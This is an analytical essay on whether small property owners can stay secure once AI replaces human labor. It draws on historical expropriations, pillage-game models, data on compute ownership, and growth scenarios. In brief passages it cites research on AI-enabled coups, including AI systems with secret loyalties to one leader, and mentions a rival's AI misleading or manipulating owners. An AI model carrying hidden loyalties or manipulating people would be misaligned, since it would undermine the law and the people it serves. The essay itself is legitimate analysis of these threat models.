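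The norm against taking territory by force probably explains some of the decline in the conquest of whole states, since Kuwait's rescuers could appeal to it to build a wide coalition. It has done much less to prevent small seizures, and it doesn't cover an attacker who bombs a country without taking land. Enforcement also depends on who breaks the norm. A coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait within seven months, but no country sent an army to take Crimea back from Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

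## Owners who cannot defend themselves and rely on law or allies

A pensioner with $200,000 in savings has no missiles, no security team and no way to retaliate, yet she can expect to keep her money. Comparing budgets can't explain this, because on the earlier figures only an owner with at least 0.013% of all wealth can hold out against a rival who has a fifth of it. If the world's private wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, that is about $65 billion, which only a few dozen people have. Most people with less still keep what they have from one year to the next.

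Owners who cannot defend themselves rely on law or on a stronger ally. Either protects them only as long as the people who could violate their property rights keep choosing not to.

### Why robbing one owner worries the others

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people keep to because each expects the others to. His example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next, and would work and invest less.

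The arithmetic supports his argument. $1 trillion split among the other 340 million or so Americans is about $3,000 each. American households own roughly $170 trillion, so the robbers would lose on average if the seizure reduced the value of other people's property by more than about 0.6%. An owner with less to seize would be even safer, provided the damage to confidence stayed the same. But a single rival that owned a fifth of that property and kept all the loot would bear only a fifth of the damage, so it would gain overall unless values fell by about 3%.

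Assadi's main evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took most land and factories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks robbed nearly every owner, so the collapse is weak evidence of what happens when a government robs only one group.

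Assadi wrote about AI systems that own property, and he agreed in the interview that there would be much less reason for his proposal if people could keep AI aligned forever. But the fear of being the next to lose one's property also applies to human owners with obedient AI.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans. People who produce nothing are an obvious group to exclude, and the productive could agree to exclude no one else. A minority owner who lives off investments is in this group, because whoever takes the assets can run them without the owner.

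Assadi answered that productive AI systems would expect to become obsolete, and so would not want a rule that allows robbing the useless. This argument applies fairly well to human owners. Anyone who saves less than the fastest savers can expect their share to shrink, like the owner in the running example, so they have a reason to protect small owners now, though an owner who expects to stay on top does not share it.

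His second answer was that the strongest AI systems would still need the weaker ones, which might strike if they expected to be robbed. Filan replied that the strongest could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. In an economy of obedient AI, the machines won't strike, so only their owners can withhold them. A rival who can seize the machines doesn't need the owners' consent.

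In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein rely on trade rather than fear to prevent conflict. They model humans and AI systems with conflicting goals, where each side does best by striking first. A treaty to leave each other alone would not help, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce small contracts, and a long series of profitable exchanges can be worth more than anything either side could win by violence.

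Applied to an owner and a rival, the argument gives a simple condition. If trade with the owner earns the rival b a year and the rival discounts future income at a rate r, the rival prefers trade when

**b/r > what it could capture − the cost of the attack**

Trade that earns the rival $30 million a year is worth $600 million at a 5% discount rate. If the rival could capture half of a $1 billion holding after spending $150 million on the attack, it would gain $350 million, so trade is better. If the holding were undefended and the rival could capture 90% of it, robbery would be better.

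The argument that trade protects owners assumes that the trade ends when the owner is gone. Salib and Goldstein likewise assume that each side has something valuable to offer. But a rival that seizes a data center and runs it still gets the computing power that it used to buy from the owner. Trade therefore gives much less protection to owners who only hold legal title than to those whose skill or cooperation the rival needs.

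### Three minorities that working states robbed

History offers a harder test, in groups that lost nearly everything under governments that went on protecting most other people's property.

| | Jews of England, 1290 | Templars in France, 1307 | Uganda's Asians, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they were | Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, some of them moneylenders | A religious military order that also provided banking | Up to 80,000 people, who ran much of trade and industry |
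| What set them apart | Religion, and a legal status as the king's dependents | Obedience to the pope, and a charge of heresy | Descent, and often a British passport |
| What the ruler gained | A very large tax grant | Cash, and income from land | Thousands of businesses to hand out |
| Who took over their work | Mostly Italian bankers | Italian bankers and royal officials | Soldiers and supporters with little experience |
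| Damage to the wider economy | Little | Little | Severe |

English kings had protected the Jews in return for heavy taxes, and by 1290 had taxed them so hard that they had little left to pay. Edward I then expelled them, and Parliament granted him a tax that raised about £116,000 from people who wanted the Jews gone. Selling the Jews' houses brought in only about £2,000.

Philip IV of France sent out secret orders in September 1307, and a month later his officials arrested Templars all over the kingdom. Few of the Templars in France were fighting men, and dozens died at the stake. The pope dissolved the order in 1312 and gave its lands to another order, the Hospitallers, who paid the French crown 200,000 livres to settle its claims. In Aragon, some Templars held out in their castles for more than a year. They lost their lands too, but many survivors received pensions.

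Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave and handed their businesses to soldiers and allies, who ruined many of them through mismanagement. One common estimate is that manufacturing output had fallen about two thirds by 1979, although general misrule and a war with Tanzania also contributed.

In each case, the ruler could target one group, and other owners could believe that only Jews, Templars or Asians were at risk. Some of them were wrong, because the same rulers also seized other groups' property. Philip had robbed France's Jews the year before he arrested the Templars, Edward seized the assets of his Italian bankers in 1294, and Amin soon took over British firms. Other owners had good reason to fear being next, but too few people acted on that fear to stop the first seizure.

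The economic damage depended on whether anyone else could do the victims' work. Italian bankers could replace the Jews and the Templars, but Amin's soldiers lacked the experience to take over from the merchants and manufacturers. Obedient AI would work for whoever seized it, so a future seizure might do as little economic damage as England's did.

Assadi discusses a similar case, the removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s. The Supreme Court had ruled in the Cherokees' favor in 1832, but they were removed anyway. Assadi argues that the removal was a serious mistake, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the Indian Wars got worse. But white settlers' titles to their own land stayed secure, and the American economy kept growing.

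The pensioner is safer than any of these groups because her savings are in the same banks and funds as millions of other people's. A government could hardly write a rule that took her money and spared theirs. A minority owner can get similar protection by holding ordinary assets under the same laws as many others. Owning something under a special charter, or owning a unique data center, makes it easier for a government to write a rule that takes from that owner alone.

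### Buying protection from someone stronger

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters studies how very rich people defend their fortunes. According to a review in La Vie des idées, he sorts societies into four types by whether the rich use violence themselves and whether they live under collective institutions or more personal rule.

| Type | Who has the weapons | What restrains the strong | Example |
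|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each rich owner | Only other owners' weapons | Rival chiefdoms |
| Ruling | Each rich owner | Codes of conduct among the owners | Mafia dons |
| Sultanistic | One ruler | The ruler's own judgment | Suharto's Indonesia |
| Civil | The state | Impersonal law | The United States |

The rich disarm when a ruler or a state defends their property for them. *Winters on oligarchy* (2011), a blog post about Winters's book, notes that armed owners who govern together often end up fighting each other or under one man's rule. Suharto kept Indonesia's rich safe for years, but when his grown children began looting, the wealthy abandoned him and he fell. Law-governed states can also collapse if they stop protecting the property of the rich. In an interview with FORO (2025), Winters said that when Latin American voters threatened oligarchs, democracy was usually the first thing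 lost.

A very rich minority can therefore discipline its protector if it acts together, but one small owner can't. A small owner can offer a fee, and the trade condition gives its minimum size. If a protector could take half of an undefended $1 billion holding at no cost and discounts at 5%, the owner must pay it at least $25 million a year to make protection the better choice. That is 2.5% of the holding, whatever the holding's size. Paying also fails when the client runs out of money or somebody offers the protector more, and both happened to the Jews of England.

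### Three owners and no police

*Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist James Jordan, models a world with no state to protect owners. Any group can rob any less powerful group, with certainty and at no cost. In the version most relevant here, a group's power is its total wealth. The table shows what can happen with three owners.

| Holdings, as % of all wealth | What can happen |
|---|---|
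| 60, 20, 20 | The first owner takes everything |
| 40, 30, 30 | Any two rob the third and end up with 50 each |
| 50, 30, 20 | The second robs the third, leaving 50, 50 and 0 |
| 50, 25, 25 | Nobody who looks ahead starts a fight |

In the last row, the first owner could easily overpower the second if the third stayed out. It would then have 75 and could rob the third as well. The third owner can foresee this, so it sides with the second, and together they match the first exactly. If the first owner invites the third to join the robbery, the third should refuse for the same reason. The two small owners can't rob each other because they are equally strong.

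A holding of 25 in the last row is therefore safe, even though a larger holding of 30 in the second row is not. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates Jordan's general result that a division is stable only if each owner has everything, nothing, or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of all wealth. For example, if eleven owners' holdings halve from 50% downward and the last two are equal, the two smallest owners can each safely hold about 0.1%. Jung also required owners to gather in one region before they could combine their power, and found that the stable divisions stayed the same if owners looked far enough ahead.

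As in the ratio form, growth changes nothing in this model if everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, but unequal growth can remove the small owners' protection. Suppose all wealth earns 10%. The owner with 50 and one owner with 25 reinvest all their earnings, while the other owner with 25 reinvests only 7 of the 10 percentage points, like the owner in the running example. A year later they have 55, 27.5 and 26.75, so the largest owner now outweighs the other two combined and can take everything.

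Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) acknowledges that the balance of power is typically delicate. This is partly because its model gives defense no advantage. If k is 15 and everyone commits all their wealth, an owner with more than 6.25% of the total could hold off everyone else combined. An owner with 1% would need allies with another 5.25%. A strong defensive advantage therefore makes many more pacts among small owners workable.

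Whether minority owners are safe also depends on how wealth turns into power. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) considers a rule in which each owner adds the square root of its wealth to its group's power. Under this rule, one owner can hold two thirds of the wealth while the other two safely hold a sixth each, because a large fortune adds less power per dollar than a small one.

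A small owner can also be safe because others need its power. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies groups in which members with a majority of the power can remove the rest but don't gain the power of those they remove. Four members with power 20, 11, 7 and 3 are stable in this kind of model. The strongest can't beat the other three, who have 21 together. The three won't remove the strongest, because the member with 11 could then remove the other two. If the weakest had only 1, the strongest could remove everyone else, so the others have good reason to keep the weakest member.

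These balances are much harder to keep when the stronger side is likely, but not certain, to win. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) uses the ratio form of the contest success function and finds that three-way stability is relatively rare. The table applies this model to holdings of 50, 25 and 25 and shows the third owner's chance of ending up with everything if the first owner attacks the second.

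| Exponent m | If the third owner helps the second | If it stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 3.42 | 25% | 12% |

At 3.42, the estimate from Second World War battles, the third owner helps and the attacker gains nothing on average. At 2, the third owner does slightly better by standing aside, and the attacker's chance of getting everything rises to 64%, compared with the 50% it already holds. Polborn and Polborn give the example of Octavian, who removed Lepidus, the weakest of Rome's three rulers, in 36 BC while Mark Antony stood aside. Octavian then defeated Antony.

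### When the state no longer needs people to obey

A ruler who wants to rob the pensioner, or to break up a pact of small owners, has always needed soldiers, clerks and police to carry out the order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could remove this limit, because systems loyal to one leader could replace the people who might have refused. It also warns that developers could hide loyalties in these systems and that small groups could have exclusive access to the strongest AI.

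In an invented example, a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI cuts the number of people to ten, that chance rises to 95%.

Real people's loyalties are not independent, though. Philip's officials kept the order against the Templars secret for a month, and Edward and Amin also found enough people to carry out their orders. Human officials have been a poor safeguard for an unpopular minority. They probably protect pensioners better, since many officials have parents and savings of their own. Replacing officials with machines may therefore add more danger for ordinary savers than for owners who were already easy to single out.

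Obedient AI would also free rulers from the trade-off between loyalty and competence in their subordinates, because it could supply both. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains that dictators put loyalists in jobs that require competence because they fear palace coups and the loss of their supporters. Suharto fell after the rich deserted him, but a ruler with an army of machines might be able to ignore their departure.

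*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes an economic version of the argument. States that live off oil have less reason to invest in their citizens, because they don't depend on the citizens' work or taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on any state that gets most of its income from machines.

This threatens owners as well as workers. The state could still tax the owners' machines, but it could also seize them. Suppose a $1 billion business earns $100 million a year and pays a quarter of it in tax. If output falls by 80% after a seizure, as Russian industry's did after 1917, the state gets $20 million a year instead of $25 million in tax. If AI keeps the business running with a loss of only 10%, the state gets $90 million. Owners have been protected partly because states run seized businesses badly, and capable AI would weaken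 that protection. A seizure would still discourage other people from investing, but that matters less to a state that can build its own machines.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the oil argument. It had a working democracy and independent courts before it found oil in 1969, and it has kept both. That suggests strong institutions can outlast a state's dependence on its citizens' taxes, but Norway still relied on people to staff its courts, police and army.

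Other owners would also have obedient AI, so a ruler might still face a coalition. As in the three-owner game, a coalition helps only while the ruler's forces are weaker than everyone else's combined, after allowing for any advantage of defense. It could not threaten a state that gave its own army most of the machines.

A better safeguard depends on who counts as the owner of the army's AI. If the owner is the head of government, perfect obedience lets one person order any seizure. If the owner is the state acting through its laws, the same systems should refuse to take the pensioner's savings without a court's approval. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that AI in government and the military obey the law rather than any individual. Soldiers and officials have the most power to insist on this while the government still needs them.

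## Whether security in an AI economy depends on share of compute

If neither courts nor allies protect an owner, it has to rely on its own machines to defend itself. In an economy run by AI, what those machines can do depends largely on computing power (compute). A minority owner's compute may grow enormously even as its share of the world's compute shrinks. The danger depends on what a rival does with its larger share.

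### Three uses for a larger share

A rival with more compute can search longer for ways in, get better models sooner, or put more machines into the field.

| What the rival does | Can a fixed amount of defense answer it? | What the owner otherwise has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Searches longer for flaws | Yes, if the flaws are finite and repairs last | The rival's search speed |
| Gets better models sooner | No | The date of access |
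| Fields more drones, robots or other machines | Only where attackers run out of room | The rival's numbers, after allowing for k |

A rival gains nothing by searching longer for flaws if the owner has fixed them all, but if new flaws keep appearing, whoever searches faster usually finds them first.

However much an owner searches its systems for flaws with an old model, it won't be fully prepared for a rival with a better one. To respond, the owner needs the better model at about the same time as the rival and enough compute to search its own systems, but it doesn't need as much compute as the rival.

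A small owner that trained its own models would fall far behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If an owner had a thirtieth of a rival's compute and both totals grew that fast, the owner would take about two and a half years to reach the rival's present scale. Better algorithms would shorten the delay. But open-weight models are only about half a year behind on cyber tasks, so the owner would do better to rent or download a model.

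Attacks by physical machines such as drones are the hardest to defend against on a fixed budget, because 1,000 more drones usually require many more interceptions. The exception is when attackers get in each other's way, as in the invasion model. Share of compute is also a less complete measure here, because factories, energy and raw materials limit how many machines an owner can build.

### Who has the compute now

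Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned over 70%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling supplied the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

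The five companies' combined share of this market rose fairly slowly, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The amount of compute a single user has can change much faster. OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in two years.

If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the total was about 20 million, and 1% of it is about 200,000, nearly twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2023. An owner who had as much as OpenAI used then and added nothing would have about 0.5% of the total two years later, even if every chip still worked.

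Owning chips and using them are different things.

| AI developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly Amazon and Google |
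| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

These five developers together used about 6 million of the 20 million, or 31%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation. That is higher than its 9% share of all chips sold, probably because many chips had reached buyers but weren't yet running. The five together still probably used less than half of the compute in operation.

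Companies can therefore lead in AI while owning almost none of the hardware. A small owner could also rent compute, but would be safe only while the cloud company kept supplying it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the estimates attribute rented compute to the cloud company, so they are a better guide to who could cut others off than to who runs the most AI. They also don't show who controls the Chinese chips or which government could seize a data center.

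### Copying what larger owners do

A rival's larger share would matter less if a small owner could do the same things on a smaller scale. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this idea, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumed that for any strategy an AI system that doesn't share people's goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain similar influence.

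The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. An owner asks its own AI for the best way to gain resources, and if that AI is as good as a rival's, it should find an equally good plan without spying on the rival. The assumption suggests that owners with obedient AI can each keep roughly the share they start with.

Christiano compared groups of similar size, so for a minority owner the copied strategy also has to work at a small fraction of the scale. Buying shares in every large company works at that scale, but fighting may not, as the ratio form of the contest success function shows. Suppose an owner with 1% of the world's resources fights a rival with 30%. Both commit everything, the winner takes the whole 31%, and a dollar of defense counts the same as a dollar of attack.

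| Exponent m | Owner's chance of winning | Owner's average share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 3.42 | 0.0009% | 0.0003% |

When m is 1, the owner's average share after the fight is still 1%, as the assumption predicts. But the owner loses everything 97% of the time, so keeping its share on average gives it little protection. When m is above 1, size is an advantage in itself, and copying fails to preserve the owner's share even on average.

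Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several concern the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Those mostly don't apply if every system obeys its owner, but others still do.

Threats are probably the most serious problem for a small owner. A rival can threaten to destroy things, but the reasoning behind the assumption treats the contest as zero-sum, with one side gaining whatever the other loses. Suppose a rival threatens to start a fight with a 40% chance of ruining both sides unless the owner hands over a fifth of its holding. An owner who believes the threat does better to comply. The owner's AI could compose the same threat, but nobody would believe it from an owner known to be cautious. Some rivals may also simply want others to have less, and an owner who only wants to keep its own property gains nothing by imitating them.

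People also have to protect their bodies, while a rival that cares only about its machines does not. A shelter is partly a fixed cost, so a large absolute holding helps pay for one. But owners also have to stay in contact with the world to direct their property, and a rival's AI may use that contact to mislead or manipulate them. Cutting off all contact would protect them from this but leave no one in charge of the property.

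Preferences matter too. The owner in the running example wants to live off part of the income, so it cannot copy a rival that reinvests everything. Groups with a simple goal, such as the fastest possible growth, may also cooperate more easily than groups whose members want many different things.

Disasters that would ruin everyone are an exception that favors small owners. Preventing one is worth 30 times as much to an owner with 30% of the world's wealth as to an owner with 1%, so the larger owner has more reason to pay for prevention. The smaller one benefits even if it pays nothing.

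Christiano thought the assumption was mostly true, although at least one reader thought his list of exceptions was a good argument that it's mostly false. For a minority owner, the assumption seems roughly right in open markets, where anyone can invest in the same companies, but it seems to be a poor guide to conflicts.

Markets can favor size as well. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies significant economies of scale and scope in large AI models, which may push the industry toward fewer firms. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, takes the opposing view, describing the industry as highly innovative despite having only a few firms.

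Training is the clearest source of economies of scale, because a developer trains a model once however many people use it. If training a leading model took 0.5% of the world's compute for a year, it would use half of what an owner with 1% has, but only a sixtieth of what a rival with 30% has. An owner who can rent the model doesn't need to train one. So economies of scale in training endanger a small owner mainly when whoever has the best model refuses to sell access to it.

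### Whether a lead compounds

A lead could also grow until copying becomes hopeless. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how this might happen without an attack or a broken treaty. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. Once AI and robots can do all the work, though, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output and so still more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with

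Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − h·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and h sets the overall speed. A larger Y₀ makes the bottom of the fraction shrink faster, so the larger economy pulls away.

The table applies the formula to two pairs that don't trade with each other. In one, a leader with 60% of world output faces everyone else combined. In the other, a rival with 30% faces an owner with 1%.

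| Growth of the larger side so far | Leader's share of world output | Rival's output as a multiple of the owner's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30 |
| 2-fold | 67% | 59 |
| 10-fold | 86% | 291 |
| 100-fold | 98% | 2,901 |

By the last row, the owner is about 3% richer than at the start and the rival is 100 times richer.

Few owners would be that isolated. When countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if it acted alone, the other 75% could outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output.

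It considers this plausible for the leader in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The American economy is now about a third the size of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73%.) The United States and its allies already have more than half. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first, but a country that expected its economy to double every year or faster might accept the loss.

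Copying is a much bigger obstacle. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy a robot and take it apart, train a model on another model's output, or hire people who know how something works. Forethought also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, and the new machines would then be in those countries. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

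The current American government's policy doesn't look like such an effort. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which also compares AI to the industrial revolution, describes a plan to achieve dominance partly by exporting technology. Exports may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries machines to use and study. Export controls, however, restrict some countries' access to advanced chips.

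A critic in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become rare once AI systems do the research, because no people would know the secrets and obedient systems wouldn't sell them. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is a fair point about spies, but using AI systems for research would do less to stop others from learning from the leader's products, and a leader that sold none would have trouble paying for materials and factories.

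The leader would also need things that only a few others can supply, such as the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for advanced chip production. If the leader's advantage will last six months, ASML can demand a large part of the profit, or wait and deal with somebody else. An owner with something equally scarce has much more bargaining power than its share of wealth suggests. Owners who only hold shares in common assets lack this power, but they don't have to stay the same size like the isolated owner in the table, because they can buy part of the leader's growth.

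People might also refuse to join a bloc that excludes others, for fear of being excluded themselves later. Forethought imagines 100 people with 1% each, of whom 51 trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until only two people are left and neither is a majority. A randomly chosen member of the first 51 would have about a 4% chance of being one of those two. But Forethought doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

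Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first captured most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. If one country captured all of it and its output rose a billionfold, it would be about 100 billion times richer than an owner who still had 1% of the old economy. No plausible cost advantage for defense would make up for that gap, so only a defense that stops any attacker, however rich, would help.

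A single company might also outgrow everyone, though Forethought considers this less likely. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company with a monopoly on leading AI and $1 trillion of capital would pass that after doubling its capital nine times, which would take nine months if machines could reproduce themselves every month. Forethought expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AI reaches human level. At that rate, nine doublings would take nine years, a long time to keep a monopoly. In a later note in the piece, Forethought calls faster doubling more plausible.

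### What two essays assume about ownership

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in an earlier essay that people who have capital when AI replaces human labor will keep a permanent advantage, because money will be able to buy any amount of talent and people without money will no longer be able to work their way up. Scott Alexander restates the argument in his reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In his version, everyone will have access to about equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return, which will keep the distribution of wealth roughly fixed while the economy grows enormously.

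On this account, a minority owner who reinvests everything keeps the same share forever without spending anything on security. That is true only if the owner's property claim is still honored when the owner can no longer defend it. If states stop needing their citizens, as Laine expects, something else has to protect that claim.

Alexander considers the possibility that superintelligent AI will distribute wealth according to its own judgment, making ordinary property relations meaningless. He isn't optimistic about this, because companies and governments would each rather have AI that obeys them. He thinks governments will quite likely stay in charge. They might require AI to obey the state over its developer, or power might be spread so widely that nobody can assemble 51% of the powerful actors to overthrow the government.

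If the 51% figure is right, a small owner's property is secure only while larger players are in a stalemate. The figure applies only if attack and defense are evenly matched. If defense has a large advantage, a government or an owner could survive against a coalition with far more than half of all power. If attack has the advantage, a much smaller group might be able to defeat them. Neither essay considers what defense costs. A government strong enough to protect owners could also tax them, and Alexander thinks voters might tax great fortunes until they are no larger than everyone else's.

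### An owner with 1% and a rival with 30%

The world has 20 million H100-equivalents. An owner with 1% of them has 200,000, and a rival with 30% has 6 million, slightly more than Google has. If each devotes 1% of its compute to their conflict, the owner uses 2,000 and the rival uses 60,000.

Suppose first that the owner's software has a finite number of flaws, that repairs last, and that no new flaws appear. Finding and fixing all the flaws takes the equivalent of 10,000 chips running for a month (an invented figure). The rival can find every flaw in five days. The owner needs five months to find and fix them, but after that the rival has no flaws left to exploit, even if it also uses its other 5.94 million chips.

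Now suppose the outcome of the contest depends on the ratio. In a race to find each new flaw, the owner's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined search effort. In a fight between machines in the field, k is 15 and m is 1. The table shows what changes the result in each case.

| Situation | Finite flaws: time to close them all | New flaws: owner finds each one first | Machines in the field: owner holds out |
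|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 months | 3% | 33% |
| Everyone's compute grows tenfold | 2 weeks | 3% | 33% |
| Instead, the owner devotes 10% of its compute | 2 weeks | 25% | 83% |
| Instead, the rival's share doubles to 60% | 5 months | 2% | 20% |

Growth in everyone's compute helps a small owner only when its systems have a finite number of flaws, and a richer rival hurts it only when the outcome depends on the ratio of their compute. Devoting more of its compute to defense helps in every case, so a small owner that cares far more about its property than the rival does can partly make up for its size.

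In the finite case, absolute wealth lets an owner find and close flaws faster, but it doesn't make up for late access to better models. Suppose a new model appears every six months and reveals another batch of flaws that takes the same amount of work to close. An owner who gets each model when its rival does and takes five months to close the flaws is exposed for five months out of every six. With ten times the compute, it would be exposed for about two weeks. But an owner who gets each model six months late is always exposed, however much compute it has.

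The finite case is most likely for small, rarely changed programs that the owner can prove correct or search fully before use. It also becomes more likely if model improvements level off, because the owner could then finish the last search. Firefox still needed many fixes in November 2026, which suggests that large programs may not be in this position yet.

The ratio is a better guide when attackers and defenders keep using up each other's resources, as with drones and interceptors, or when new targets keep appearing. It is probably also a better guide for bribery and persuasion, since a richer rival can always make a larger offer or try more people.

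An owner has some influence over which case applies. It can keep valuable assets behind a small system that seldom changes, keep few of them where machines could reach them, and avoid software that needs constant revision. But in a fast-growing economy, competitors who adopt every new tool may earn more. An owner who keeps its defensive task finite may therefore lose share faster, which would weaken it in any contest that does depend on the ratio.
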